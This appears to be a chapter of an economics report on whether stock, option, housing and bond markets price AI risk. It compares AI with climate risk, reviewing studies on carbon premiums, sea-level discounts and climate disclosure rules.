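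The possibility of extinction lowers the premium because insurance is worthless if nobody survives to collect. In the two-outcome example, if a fifth of singularities killed everyone, the price of the AI share would fall by 1.9 and that of the other share by 0.7, so the gap would shrink from 6.0 to 4.8. Extinction through AI lowers the ratio of the AI share's price to the other's because it removes some of the futures in which AI shares would have paid most, while extinction from an unrelated cause would leave that ratio unchanged.

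The calibrated premium depends heavily on how bad displacement would be. In a more extreme version, total consumption rises tenfold but the household's share falls to a twentieth of its earlier level, so its consumption halves. Protection is then so valuable that the model gives no finite price for AI shares. Chen compares the model's ratios with the technology-heavy Nasdaq index, which has risen roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. He concedes that the comparison is loose, since the Nasdaq includes many companies that have little to do with AI and part of its lead comes from faster earnings growth. He also warns in the preface that one proposition, about households wanting to block AI development, is wrong as written, though the error does not affect the valuations.

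### Alpha, beta and the price of a risk

If AI shares are insurance, they should earn low returns on average. To test claims like this, economists must first remove the part of a share's return that is unrelated to AI.

A share's beta is the amount it typically moves when something else moves by one unit. A share that tends to rise 1.2% when the market rises 1% has a market beta of 1.2. If the market beats Treasury bills by 1% a month on average, this share should beat them by 1.2%. If the share instead beats them by 1.5%, the extra 0.3% is its alpha. Researchers usually also allow for other known patterns, such as the difference in returns between small and large companies. An alpha can be the reward for a risk that these adjustments leave out, or it can come from mispricing or luck.

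Researchers can estimate a share's beta against anything that varies over time, including the amount of news about AI risk. To test whether investors earn more for holding shares with a high beta, they can use a Fama–MacBeth regression. For each month, they compare all shares and estimate how much more a share earned for each extra unit of beta. The average of these monthly estimates is the price of risk. Dividing it by its standard error gives the t-statistic, and a value above about 2 is significant at the 5% level.

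The sign of a factor's price of risk matters as much as its size. It should be negative for a factor that measures bad news, because shares that rise on bad news are insurance.

### Four kinds of news about AI risk

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) applies these methods to newspaper coverage. Shen started with 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained both an AI term, such as "chatbot", and a word for risk, such as "threat". A topic model, which groups words that tend to appear together, found 18 topics in these articles. Shen reviewed the 20 leading articles in each topic and kept the 14 topics in which at least five of the 20 discussed harm from AI.

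Shen then compared the topics with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks into seven domains. A language model measured how close each topic's main words were in meaning to the repository's definitions. Four domains matched at least one topic: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. For each of these, Shen added up the day's coverage and subtracted the amount predicted from the previous day's coverage. The resulting four series of surprises are the news factors.

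At the end of each month, Shen estimated every share's beta on each factor from three months of daily returns, sorted the shares into five groups and tracked them over the next month. The shares with the highest misinformation betas beat those with the lowest by 0.49% to 0.57% a month in alpha, or 6% to 7% a year. The raw difference in returns, 0.43% a month, was not significant. The Fama–MacBeth regressions gave stronger results. The price of misinformation risk was positive and significant in all 30 versions, and also significant in the months before ChatGPT. None of the 90 estimates for the other three factors was significant.

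The positive sign is odd, because the price of risk should be negative if more news about misinformation were bad for investors. Shen argues that the sign is positive because the heaviest coverage mostly concerned regulation, such as the EU AI Act, American executive orders and voluntary safety commitments by technology companies. Such news clarifies the rules, which is good for companies planning large investments, and companies with high misinformation betas do tend to invest more. The explanation is plausible, but Shen arrived at it after seeing which events had produced the peaks in coverage. The factor also comes from a single topic that covers elections, government policy and online platforms. The result is therefore better evidence that investors price AI policy than that they price false information.

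The null results for the other three factors are weak evidence that investors ignore those risks. Most of the variation in the measured betas was noise, and a test can't detect a reward for exposure if the top and bottom groups are equally exposed. Even for misinformation, the gap in beta between those groups shrank by about 95% in the month after sorting. For malicious use, the group with the higher beta before sorting had the lower beta afterwards.

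Timing may be part of the problem. Shen matches each day's news with returns on the next trading day, to ensure that investors could have read it. If prices react on the day itself, as they should in an efficient market, the betas leave out most of the reaction. Another problem is that a single factor can mix different stories. The socioeconomic domain combines news about job losses with news about the electricity demand of data centres, and the two could move the same share in opposite directions.

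Shen's method could not test the domain closest to catastrophic risk, AI system safety and failures. That domain received no weight from any topic, even though the articles included one about a leading AI researcher's fear of human extinction. The zero weight reflects how the topics' words matched the definitions and is not evidence of what investors believe.

A risk can lower share prices and still have a price of zero in these regressions, even when it is measured well. A lawsuit over a faulty AI product reduces the value of the company that sold it, but investors who own hundreds of companies need no extra return for bearing that risk. Once the share price has fallen by the expected cost, the share earns a normal return. Liability for harm could therefore matter a great deal to one developer without appearing as a risk premium.

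### Shares that move with AI use

Data on AI use avoid the need to interpret newspaper articles. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, analysed 380 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models. They combined the weekly growth of tokens, spending and users into one factor, estimated each share's beta on it over 13 weeks, and measured returns in the following week.

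Between March 2024 and March 2026, the fifth of shares with the highest betas beat the fifth with the lowest by 0.60 percentage points a week, or about 37% a year compounded. The difference was 1.7 percentage points over the five days around major model releases, and it was still 0.34 points a week with release weeks excluded. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the S&P 500 around releases, but an index can stay flat while some of its shares rise and others fall.

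The difference was 0.52 points a week for betas on the use of closed models and a statistically insignificant 0.23 points for open ones. Björkegren also compared technology shares and expected market volatility around open and closed releases, but those results were too noisy to support a conclusion.

Borri and colleagues note that earlier research on other technologies inferred a negative price of risk when innovators share little of their gains with other households, which is the same mechanism as in Chen's model. High returns on AI exposure could still be consistent with this insurance reading, because they cover only two years, and AI improved faster than most forecasters expected. Insurance gains value when the disaster it covers becomes more likely. In Chen's model, if investors raise the yearly chance of a singularity from 0.1% to 1%, AI shares rise from 10.4 to 26.5 times their dividends,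 and existing owners earn a very high return.

Borri and colleagues accept that revised expectations could explain their result, and a difference of 37% a year is hard to explain otherwise. The test is also indirect, because the portfolio is quite different from a collection of AI companies. Betas on AI use are highest in retail and lowest in health care.

### The price of crash protection

Option prices can reveal investors' fear of a crash that has not happened. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price. If that price is far below the current share price, the put pays only after a large fall, so investors who fear a crash bid up these puts relative to other puts.

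Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, looked for this pattern after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They left out technology companies to focus on firms that use AI. They used each firm's ESG rating, a score for its environmental, social and governance record, to measure how well it would handle problems such as data breaches or algorithmic discrimination. Firms with higher ratings did suffer fewer cyber attacks and data breaches over the next two years.

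Protection against large falls became relatively more expensive for firms with low ratings, although the t-statistic of 1.83 falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Skewness, which measures how far option prices lean towards large losses, moved in the same direction, and the effect was significant. Both effects came mainly from the social part of the ratings. Neither was detectably larger for firms more exposed to AI, although one would expect a difference if AI were the cause. Ceccarelli and Wang point out that their options sample was small and noisy.

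The evidence from share prices is clearer. Over about two weeks, after adjusting for the market, the lowest-rated fifth of firms lost 2.9% while the highest-rated fifth gained 1.0%. This time the effect of ratings was much stronger among firms with high exposure to AI. Analysts' profit forecasts for the two groups did not diverge, so Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had started to demand a higher return for the risk of an AI-related disaster at a badly run firm.

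A single date is weak evidence for that conclusion. On the day ChatGPT appeared, the chairman of the Federal Reserve also signalled slower interest rate rises, and American shares jumped about 3%. Ceccarelli and Wang therefore repeated the test around 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board unexpectedly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The dismissal revealed nothing new about what AI could do, but it drew attention to disputes about safety. Low-rated firms again did worse, especially those exposed to AI, which strengthens the conclusion, though it still rests on only two events.

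If investors demanded a higher return, they should have received it later. Among AI-exposed firms, the low-rated ones beat the high-rated ones by about 55% over 2023 and 2024, compared with 16% among less exposed firms. Ceccarelli and Wang treat the difference as consistent with a risk premium, but warn that it comes from a small group of shares. The difference is far too large to be only a risk premium. The alpha is 0.08% to 0.09% a day, or more than 20% a year. If investors had begun to demand such a return in November 2022, even for two years, the prices of these shares should have fallen by about 30%. They fell by a small fraction of that, so most of the later gain must have other causes, including luck.

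The price of crash protection has also become a weaker predictor of share returns. Li and Wang (2026), in *Option-Implied Signals and Crash Risk*, examined 12.36 million daily observations on American companies. From 2015 to 2019, shares with unusually expensive crash protection tended to earn low returns in the following month (t = −5.5). From 2023 to 2026, when a few very large AI-related companies dominated the market, the relationship was about a quarter as strong and no longer statistically significant. Expensive puts on an AI company still show demand for protection, but they are weak evidence that its shares are about to fall.

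### Winners and losers from capability news

The size of any insurance premium on AI shares depends on whether other shares also protect against displacement. A company that replaces its office staff with AI may become more profitable, which would partly insure its shareholders. Borri and colleagues cite a study by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang that found that, after ChatGPT's release, the shares of firms whose workers were most exposed to AI rose about 5% relative to those of the least exposed firms.

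By early 2026 investors were less sure that employers would gain from AI. Software shares fell sharply, and IBM's fell 13% on 23 February. According to the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, one trigger was a scenario by Citrini Research in which AI raises output while white-collar workers lose the income they used to spend. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) treats announcements about AI's abilities as a way to study how such news reaches share prices. If AI can modernise old computer code quickly, for example, investors should expect lower profits at some companies and higher profits at others.

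The Kent Clark Center asked a panel of finance experts whether an AI productivity boom in services would substantially reduce the share prices of firms with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61% of responses were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. If those who disagreed are right, a household worried about its wages could protect itself with a broad share fund, and AI shares would warrant only a small premium. If AI instead badly hurts ordinary employers as well as their workers, few assets other than AI shares would protect the household.

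### Three readings of high AI share prices

AI shares may be expensive because investors expect large profits, because they want insurance against displacement, or because they are paying too much. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) lists similar explanations, including low discount rates and the hope of reselling at a higher price, and concludes that no single test can settle whether AI is a bubble.

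One common test looks for explosive growth, meaning that a price rises at an accelerating rate that ordinary random movements would rarely produce. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) uses this test and describes the steep rises in AI-exposed shares between 2020 and 2025 as suggestive of a speculative bubble. The test can date a boom but has trouble identifying its cause. Prices would also have risen steeply if investors had gradually come to see displacement as more likely, or if they had kept raising their profit forecasts for good reasons.

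Low returns in future would not settle the matter either, because both insurance and overvaluation imply them. Nor do the falls of late 2026, since investors may have lowered their profit forecasts, become less worried about displacement or stopped overpaying. The readings differ in what shareholders think they are buying:

| Reading | Return that shareholders expect | Return they get on average | Profits compared with forecasts |
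|---|---|---|---|
| Expected profits | Normal | Normal | About as forecast |
| Insurance | Low | Low, but high if displacement occurs | About as forecast |
| Overvaluation | Normal or high | Low | Below forecast |

The best way to distinguish buying AI shares as insurance from overpaying for them would be to ask the owners what return they expect and compare their answers with what they later earn. Someone who buys insurance knows that it will probably lose money, whereas someone who overpays expects a gain and is disappointed. The comparison needs many years of data because a few good or bad years for AI could hide the differences.

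Data on who buys the shares would give an earlier answer. If insurance is important, people whose jobs AI threatens should own more AI shares than people with similar savings in safer jobs. The little evidence available suggests the opposite. In the Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, workers who worried about losing their jobs to AI expected to save less than others. Many of them may have had no money to spare, and wealthier people own most shares, so the survey does not rule out an insurance motive among the investors who set prices. Investors do discuss profits and bubbles, but nobody has yet shown that those who set prices buy AI shares as insurance.

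Share sales by private AI companies offer another test, because they let the public buy some of the equity that Chen's model assumes they can't. If part of the price of existing AI shares reflects their value as insurance, that part should shrink when investors can buy better insurance. But existing shares might also fall because investors sell them to buy the new ones. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to check whether the buyers of the new shares are people who could lose income to AI.

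## Climate risk in the prices of houses, bonds and shares

Economists testing whether investors price AI risk have only a few years of data. They have spent much longer on the same question about climate change, another danger that is uncertain, very large and mostly in the future. In *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon* (Carney, 2015), a speech to insurers, Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, argued that finance might neglect climate change because the worst damage will come later than businesses, politicians and regulators plan for. Central banks look about two years ahead when they set interest rates and about ten when they try to prevent financial crises. Once climate change is within ten years of threatening the financial system, it may be too late to stop.

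Carney described three kinds of loss. Floods and storms destroy property. Victims may sue the companies they hold responsible, possibly decades later. The move away from fossil fuels could make some assets worthless, because the world can probably burn only a fifth to a third of its proven reserves of oil, gas and coal if it is to keep warming below two degrees. He feared that investors would realise this suddenly, which could destabilise markets and make credit scarce. He wanted companies to disclose their emissions so that prices could adjust gradually.

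The risk of a flood in 2090 can lower a house's price today even if no owner plans more than a decade ahead. Someone who buys the house for five years cares what the next buyer will pay, and that buyer cares what the one after will pay. But the risk lowers the price only if buyers think about it or expect later buyers to.

### How far ahead investors look

After a large generation is born, it is easy to predict that demand will rise for bicycles in a few years and for nursing homes much later. DellaVigna and Pollet (2007) used such forecasts to test whether American investors look ahead. When demand for an industry's products was forecast to grow one percentage point a year faster five to ten years ahead, its shares earned an extra 5 to 10 percentage points over the next year. Forecast demand growth in the nearer future did not predict returns.

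We would expect this if investors look about five years ahead. Suppose a baby boom will raise toy sales in seven years. Toy makers' shares hardly move at first, then rise when the increase in sales is about five years away, so anyone who used the birth statistics to buy earlier makes a profit. A strategy of this kind earned 5% to 7% a year after adjusting for risk.

Buyers of flats seem to look much further ahead. In Britain and Singapore, people can buy a home permanently, as a freehold, or for 99 to 999 years, as a leasehold. Leaseholders pay for the whole lease in advance, so the difference in price between a freehold and an otherwise identical leasehold is what buyers pay now for ownership after the lease ends. *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel, 2014) found that 100-year leaseholds cost over 10% less than otherwise identical freeholds. The data covered all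 home sales in Britain from 2004 to 2013 and in Singapore from 1995 to 2013.

That is a surprisingly large discount. If r is the yearly discount rate and g the yearly growth of rents, the share of a home's value that lies more than T years away is

e^(−(r − g) × T)

With a discount rate of 6.5% and rent growth of 0.7%, a 100-year lease should cost only 0.3% less than a freehold. A 10% discount requires a gap of 2.3 percentage points between the two rates. Buyers who accept that discount therefore put considerable weight on rents more than 100 years away.

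The two results are compatible because valuing money far in the future is different from looking for news about it. *Disaster on the Horizon* (Bernstein, Gustafson and Lewis, 2017) points out that a lease states when it ends, so there is no uncertainty about the loss. An investor in toy makers has to find the birth statistics and use them to forecast profits, and few people do that for a date seven years away.

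A 30-year Treasury ends on a fixed date, like a lease, but investors have to forecast how AI will affect its value, as with toys. The low long-term yields of 2023 might therefore have reflected inattention to AI even if bond buyers cared a great deal about the 2050s.

### Rising seas and house prices

Bernstein and colleagues studied more than 460,000 sales of American homes within a quarter of a mile of the coast between 2007 and 2016. They counted a home as exposed if a six-foot rise in average sea level would put it under water at the highest tides, which was true of about 30%. They compared exposed and unexposed homes that sold in the same month and ZIP code, had the same property type and number of bedrooms, and were at similar distances from the coast and in the same two-metre band of elevation.

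Homes exposed to sea-level rise sold for 6.6% less than unexposed homes. The discount was 14.7% for homes that a one-foot rise would flood and 4.4% for those that only a six-foot rise would flood. Rents were no lower, which suggests that exposed homes were not simply worse places to live. The rent test is not conclusive, because landlords pay for most flood repairs, so existing flood risk could lower prices without affecting rents much. But existing risk does not easily explain why buyers also paid less for homes that should stay dry for almost a century.

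*Is the Risk of Sea Level Rise Capitalized in Residential Real Estate?* (Murfin and Spiegel, 2020) found no clear effect of sea level rise risk on house prices. It compared places where the land itself is rising or sinking at different rates. The ground is sinking in Galveston, Texas, while in Juneau, Alaska, it is rising faster than the sea because the glaciers that once weighed it down have melted. If buyers take this risk into account, an extra foot of elevation should be worth more in Galveston than in Juneau. Sales from 23 coastal states between the late 1960s and 2017 showed no such pattern, and the estimates were precise enough to make a large effect unlikely.

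Both results could be correct. Comparing places where the land moves differently avoids a weakness of the other method, since higher ground may have other advantages. But it can only detect a discount if buyers know how the land is moving, and Spiegel says that land movements get little publicity. If buyers consult flood maps that show only elevation, Bernstein and colleagues would find a discount and Murfin and Spiegel would not. Murfin and Spiegel's longer sample also includes decades in which few buyers had heard of sea-level rise.

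In *The Reason Rising Seas Aren't Causing Coastal Property Value Declines* (Low, 2021), Spiegel argues that unconcerned buyers may be right, because most of today's houses will have worn out before the water arrives, and owners can rebuild on stilts or rely on sea walls that cities pay for. Federal subsidies and tax breaks for wealthy owners may also support prices. Duke University's *Why Coastal Property Values Grow Despite Climate Risks* describes a model in which coastal prices eventually fall without them. A small discount on exposed houses can therefore mean that buyers expect taxpayers to bear the loss.

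### Who sets the price of an exposed house

Bernstein and colleagues found a discount of about 10% on homes bought as investments or second homes, but on average none on homes that the buyers lived in. In places where residents worried most about climate change, however, owner-occupiers also paid about 8.5% less. After scientists published more alarming projections around 2013 and 2014, the discount on investment properties grew from 8.7% to 14.8%, while the discount on owner-occupied homes did not.

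The discount on investment properties also disappeared in especially busy markets. When many people bid for a house, the highest bidder is likely to be someone who doesn't worry about rising seas. Nobody can short a single house, so worried investors can only refuse to buy, and the price reflects the views of the least worried.

Newer studies mostly support some discount. *Sea Level Rise and Home Prices* follows homes on Long Island, New York, that sold more than once between 2000 and 2017, which removes the effect of a house's permanent features. Exposed homes gained 0.8 percentage points a year less in value than other homes, or more than a tenth of their price over the period. Part of this gap may reflect Hurricane Sandy, which flooded the area in 2012, rather than risks in the distant future.

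Barnett, Dice and colleagues (2025), in *A Market-Based Measure of Ambiguity Aversion*, projected when the sea would flood each of more than two million coastal homes. Homes projected to flood 100 years earlier sold for 8.8% to 10.5% less. This corresponds to a discount rate of about 2.34%, close to the rate in the leasehold study. But this rate is calculated on the assumption that buyers believe the projections. If many do not, those who do must be discounting the future even less.

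The same study gives preliminary estimates of how buyers treat scientific disagreement. Prices were lower where the projected flood date varied more between climate scenarios. Buyers behaved as if they started with equal weights on a mild, a moderate and a severe scenario, then shifted them to 17%, 32% and 51%. *Sea Level Rise and Effects on House Prices* (Phan and Weitzel, 2025) also concludes that house prices already reflect the distant risk, but it draws on the same research, so it is not independent confirmation.

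An experiment in *Expecting Climate Change* (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that buyers had overlooked information about flood risk. When people searching for homes across the United States were shown this information, they accepted fewer amenities in exchange for a lower flood risk, and sale prices changed. The information should have made little difference if prices had already reflected what anyone could find out. The effect was about the same in Republican and Democratic counties, so some of what looks like disbelief in climate risk may be a lack of information.

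If house prices depend on beliefs about climate risk, they can fall much faster than the sea rises. Benjamin Keys, an economist who has studied exposed homes in Florida, told Knowledge at Wharton that such markets "can unravel very quickly", because much of a home's value today depends on what people expect it to be worth later. Mortgage lenders are among the important groups that bear this risk, according to the University of Oregon's *CAS economist shows the impact of climate change on US housing*.

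### Bonds that mature before the flood

A coastal town's bonds may mature long before the sea reaches the town. *Sea Level Rise and Municipal Bond Yields* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Gustafson and colleagues, 2019) examined bonds from school districts in coastal counties. Investors began to demand higher yields from exposed districts after scientists raised their projections of sea level rise in 2013. The effect was strongest on the East Coast and in states where more people believe in climate change. It was small, which suggests that investors do not consider default likely any time soon.

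If investors are paying attention, we should expect flood risk to have a small effect on the prices of school district bonds. School districts depend on property taxes, so falling house prices could hurt them before any flood, but most of their bonds would be repaid before that happened. The effect came mainly from exposure to the worst projections, which also makes sense because a lender receives no more than the promised payments in a good outcome and loses money only in a very bad one.

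### Carbon emissions and share returns

A different climate risk for shareholders is that a government might tax carbon or restrict its use, which would hurt companies with high emissions. If investors demand compensation for this risk, those companies' shares should earn higher returns on average, at least until a government adopts such a policy.

Bolton and Kacperczyk (2019), in *Do Investors Care about Carbon Risk?*, found that shares in American companies with higher carbon emissions earned higher returns between 2005 and 2017. A rise of one standard deviation in a company's direct emissions was associated with an extra return of 1.8% a year. The figure was 2.9% for emissions from the electricity it bought and 4.0% for those of its suppliers and customers. Using the same method, they found no such premium in the 1990s, when investors paid less attention to the climate.

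A boycott could also produce high returns. If enough investors refuse to own polluting companies, the shares become cheap and the remaining owners earn more. Bolton and Kacperczyk reject this explanation because large institutions avoided only companies with high emissions intensity (emissions per dollar of sales), and only in oil and gas, utilities and the motor industry. They found a return premium for companies with higher total emissions, but none for companies with higher emissions intensity.

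Aswani, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Are Carbon Emissions Associated with Stock Returns?*, dispute that the carbon premium exists. More than 70% of the emissions figures in the standard American databases are the data vendor's estimates, which depend heavily on a company's size, growth and industry. The estimates have a correlation of 0.73 with sales, compared with 0.25 for the direct emissions that companies report. Aswani and colleagues found a clear link between returns and the estimates, but hardly any between returns and the reported figures. The apparent carbon premium may therefore be a reward for growth.

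Bolton and Kacperczyk have replied that companies which disclose their emissions should have a smaller premium, because disclosure reduces uncertainty. This could explain a difference between the two groups, but not why intensity should have no effect. Suppose a carbon tax is $50 a tonne. A company with sales of $1 billion and emissions of a million tonnes pays $50 million, or 5% of its sales. A company with twice the sales and twice the emissions pays $100 million, also 5%. Shareholders in both companies lose about the same percentage, so compensation for the risk of a tax should depend on intensity.

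Aswani and colleagues make the same point with a company that splits in two. Each half has half the emissions but is no cleaner than the original company. Bolton and Kacperczyk's critics have the better argument on this point. Bolton and Kacperczyk suggest reasons why total emissions might matter, for example that regulators may concentrate on the largest emitters, but they also call the lack of a premium for emissions intensity somewhat surprising.

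Later work has not settled the matter. Crosignani, Osambela and Pritsker (2025), in *Understanding the Pricing of Carbon Emissions*, compare seven studies. Three found that higher emissions go with higher returns, three found the opposite and one found no relationship. Crosignani and colleagues think that timing explains much of the disagreement, and express the problem in one equation:

excess return this year = γ × last year's intensity − γ × (price / dividend) × change in intensity

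Here γ is the extra yearly return that investors demand for each unit of intensity. Suppose γ is 0.1 percentage points, the share costs 40 times its yearly dividend, and intensity unexpectedly rises by one unit. The price must then fall by about 4% before investors can expect the extra 0.1 points a year. A researcher who compares this year's emissions with this year's return mostly sees the fall, and may wrongly conclude that investors do not demand a premium.

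When Crosignani and colleagues use the previous year's intensity instead, they do find a premium, even in the figures that companies report themselves. It appears mainly after the Paris climate agreement of 2015, as one would expect if policy is the reason. However, they leave out electricity generators, which have some of the highest emissions. Including them makes the premium much weaker, and among generators alone, higher intensity goes with lower returns. The premium is also weaker for large companies. The evidence for a premium is better than in 2023, but it is still fragile because the result depends on excluding the companies most exposed to a carbon tax.

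### Drought and food companies

If investors overlook a risk, the effect on returns should be the opposite, because the exposed shares start out too expensive and do badly once the losses arrive. Hong, Li and Xu studied drought, which hurts food producers and has been getting predictably worse in some places. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the three found that agricultural companies' share prices did not reflect the effect of these droughts until after the damage had occurred.

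This fits the evidence from demographics, since anyone who looked could have seen the trend. The main alternative explanation is that investors had bad luck. If droughts turned out worse than a well-informed investor would have predicted, the shares would have done badly even if their original prices were fair. The trend may have been much less certain at the time than it looks now.

### Why the same returns have several explanations

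Suppose a polluting company pays a dividend of 5 a year for ever. If investors want a return of 5%, its shares cost 100. The table shows what happens if something changes:

| What changes | Price | Average yearly return afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Investors demand 6% because they fear a carbon tax | Falls to 83 | 6% |
| Investors demand 6% because they dislike owning polluters | Falls to 83 | 6% |
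| Investors correctly expect the dividend to drop to 4.17 | Falls to 83 | 5% |
| The dividend will drop to 4.17, but nobody has noticed | Stays at 100, then falls to 83 | Less than 5% until the fall is over |

Fear of a tax and dislike of polluters have the same effect on prices and returns. The results also depend on when returns are measured. During the fall to 83, polluters return less than clean companies, and a researcher using only those years might conclude that clean companies always earn more. According to Aswani and colleagues, Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor argue that this happened in recent years. In their view, clean shares did well because concern about the environment grew unexpectedly, and owners of those shares should not expect the same gains again.

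More data would help, but only slowly. If polluters' shares returned 2 percentage points a year more than clean companies' shares, and the annual difference had a standard deviation of 10 points, it would take about 100 years for the average difference to reach a t-statistic of 2. Emissions data cover only about two decades. Researchers reduce the noise by studying thousands of companies and controlling for size and industry, but a change in investors' tastes affects all polluters at once, so adding companies does not remove that source of noise.

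Option prices can help separate some of the explanations. Fear of a sudden tax should make protection against a crash in polluters' shares more expensive, whereas mere dislike of polluters should not. Bolton and Kacperczyk cite a study by Ilhan, Sautner and Vilkov that found such protection does cost more for polluters. House prices are easier to interpret than share returns because researchers can compare nearly identical homes and check the rents, but they can't find two nearly identical companies of which only one emits carbon.

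### Where the comparison with AI holds

Some of the largest losses from AI may be many years away, and most investors will not forecast them unless prompted. Share prices may well leave out AI risks more than about five years ahead, even when the information is public, judging by the evidence from toys and droughts.

Insurers can estimate hurricane risk from past storms, but no modern city has experienced a six-foot rise in the sea and no economy has experienced transformative AI, so there are no past losses from which to calculate the probability of either risk. House buyers seem to respond to this kind of uncertainty by giving extra weight to the worst scenario. If investors treat AI the same way, disagreement among experts could lower the prices of exposed assets even when the average forecast stays the same.

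Climate risk and AI risk both include the risk of new regulation, and Shen's results suggest that investors already price AI policy. If AI developers earn unusually high returns, it would be unclear, as with carbon, whether investors were demanding compensation for the risk of strict rules or some were refusing to own the shares on principle.

### Where it fails

AI changes much faster than the climate. The sea is rising by about an eighth of an inch a year, and at that pace a six-foot rise would take more than 500 years, although scientists expect the rise to accelerate. In AI, a model in 2022 reached a mathematics score that forecasters in 2021 had expected for 2025. A faster risk is more likely to fall within the few years that investors consider. But it also leaves less time for prices to adjust gradually, as the prices of exposed American homes did over about a decade. Owners also cannot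 count on an asset wearing out before the danger arrives.

AI risk also has no agreed physical measure. Economists disagree about which emissions figures to use, but a tonne of carbon is the same everywhere, and a surveyor can measure a house's height above sea level. Borri and colleagues had to measure exposure to AI from the use of language models, and Shen from newspaper articles. Commercial ratings of companies' AI risk could easily have the same problem as carbon data. If a rating mostly reflects a company's size and industry, a link between the rating and returns shows nothing about AI.

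The largest difference between climate risk and AI risk is that people who sell a house in Miami before it floods can spend the money, whereas nobody would be alive to spend a profit from predicting human extinction. The climate studies are therefore a useful guide to how investors might price regulation, liability and displacement from AI, but a poor guide to how they would price extinction.

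## Climate disclosure rules and what they changed

Carney wanted companies to publish their exposure to climate change so that prices could adjust before the losses came. Suppose the shares of ten companies are worth 100 each, and a carbon tax would cut one company's shares to 50 and leave the other nine unharmed. The chance of the tax rises from zero by 20 percentage points a year, reaching certainty after five years. If the exposed company publishes its emissions, its shares lose 10 a year, and a bank that has lent against them can ask for more collateral each time. If investors don't know which company is exposed, all ten shares fall gradually to 95. When the first tax bill arrives, nine recover to 100 and the tenth falls from 95 to 50 at once.

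The loss is the same with or without disclosure. Disclosure lets investors know early who will bear it, but the tax can still surprise them. If the government announces the tax when investors put its chance at 20%, the exposed company's shares fall from 90 to 50 in a day, however good its reports are.

Prices can adjust gradually only if companies publish comparable figures, whether good or bad, and if investors use them. The research on birth statistics and toy makers suggests that many investors don't look for such figures, although home buyers did respond when they saw flood risks while searching for a house.

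In theory, companies might report honestly without any law. If investors assume the worst about a company that publishes nothing, the cleanest company gains by publishing. The cleanest of the rest then has the same reason to publish, and so on, until only the dirtiest stays silent. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981. It fails if publishing is expensive, if nobody can check the figures, or if investors can't tell whether a silent company has measured anything.

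### The task force and the international standard

In December 2015 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the financial regulators of the largest economies and which Carney then chaired, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures. Its recommendations of June 2017 have four headings:

- Governance covers what the board and senior managers do about climate risk.
- Strategy covers how climate change could affect the company's business and finances.
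- Risk management covers how the company finds, ranks and handles these risks.
- Metrics and targets are the figures the company tracks, including its emissions, and its goals for them.

Under strategy, the task force also asked for scenario analysis, in which a company works out how it would fare in several futures, including one where warming stays at two degrees or less. An electricity company might assume a carbon tax of $100 a tonne in 2035 and calculate which of its power stations would lose money. It doesn't have to say how likely the tax is, which makes the exercise possible, but investors can't compare the results of companies that assume different taxes.

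In June 2023, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) turned the recommendations into a standard, IFRS S2. The ISSB is part of the foundation behind the accounting rules used in most countries outside the United States. IFRS S2 keeps the four headings and requires scenario analysis and emissions figures. Scope 1 emissions come from the company itself, Scope 2 from producing the energy it buys, and Scope 3 from its suppliers and customers. The task force then disbanded, and the ISSB took over monitoring climate reports.

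IFRS S2 binds companies only where a government or regulator adopts it. By 22 July 2026, 35 jurisdictions had adopted the ISSB's standards on a voluntary or mandatory basis and 11 more planned to, according to S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026). South Korea has lowered the asset threshold for its planned requirement, which starts in 2028, from 30 trillion won to 10 trillion. Brazil, by contrast, replaced mandatory reporting in June with "comply or explain", which lets a company skip the standard if it gives its reasons.

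Britain made the same choice when the Financial Conduct Authority dropped its January 2026 proposal to make climate reporting compulsory for listed companies. It did so after complaints about cost and competitiveness, according to Cyprus Mail's *Britain’s financial regulator scales back corporate climate rules* (2026). Listed companies will instead comply or explain under British versions of the ISSB's standards for financial years from 2027, and Davis Polk's *UK Listed Companies To Report Under New Sustainability Standards From 2027* (2026) notes that those falling short no longer need to commit to a date for full compliance. Comply-or-explain rules can still produce a lot of reports. The regulator found that 92% of the 2025 annual reports from Britain's 350 largest listed companies complied with the task force's framework.

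### The American rule that never took effect

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted its own climate rule by three votes to two on 6 March 2024. The rule would have required companies to describe their material climate risks and how they manage them, and to report the costs of severe weather in their audited accounts. Larger companies would also have had to publish their Scope 1 and 2 emissions if these were material.

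Opponents sued almost immediately, and the SEC suspended the rule on 4 April 2024. According to the SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), the agency voted under new leadership on 27 March 2025 to stop defending the rule in court, and the court paused the case that September until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or resumed its defence. The SEC proposed to repeal the rule entirely on 29 May 2026. According to Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026), the proposal drew more than 19,000 comments, most of them form letters, and the SEC told the court on 31 August that it was still reviewing them. Until a repeal is final, the rule remains suspended and the SEC's 2010 guidance on climate risks still applies.

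California has gone further than the federal government, but only part of its programme has survived in court so far. On 9 November 2026, one day before the first reports were due, a federal appeals court allowed the state to require large companies to report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions. It blocked the Scope 3 requirement and a second law that makes companies report climate-related financial risks. Simpson Thacher (2026) explains that the court treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech, which a state can regulate more easily, and the rest as noncommercial speech. The ruling is preliminary, but if the distinction holds, a state that wanted AI disclosure would probably find it easier to require measured quantities than discussions of risk.

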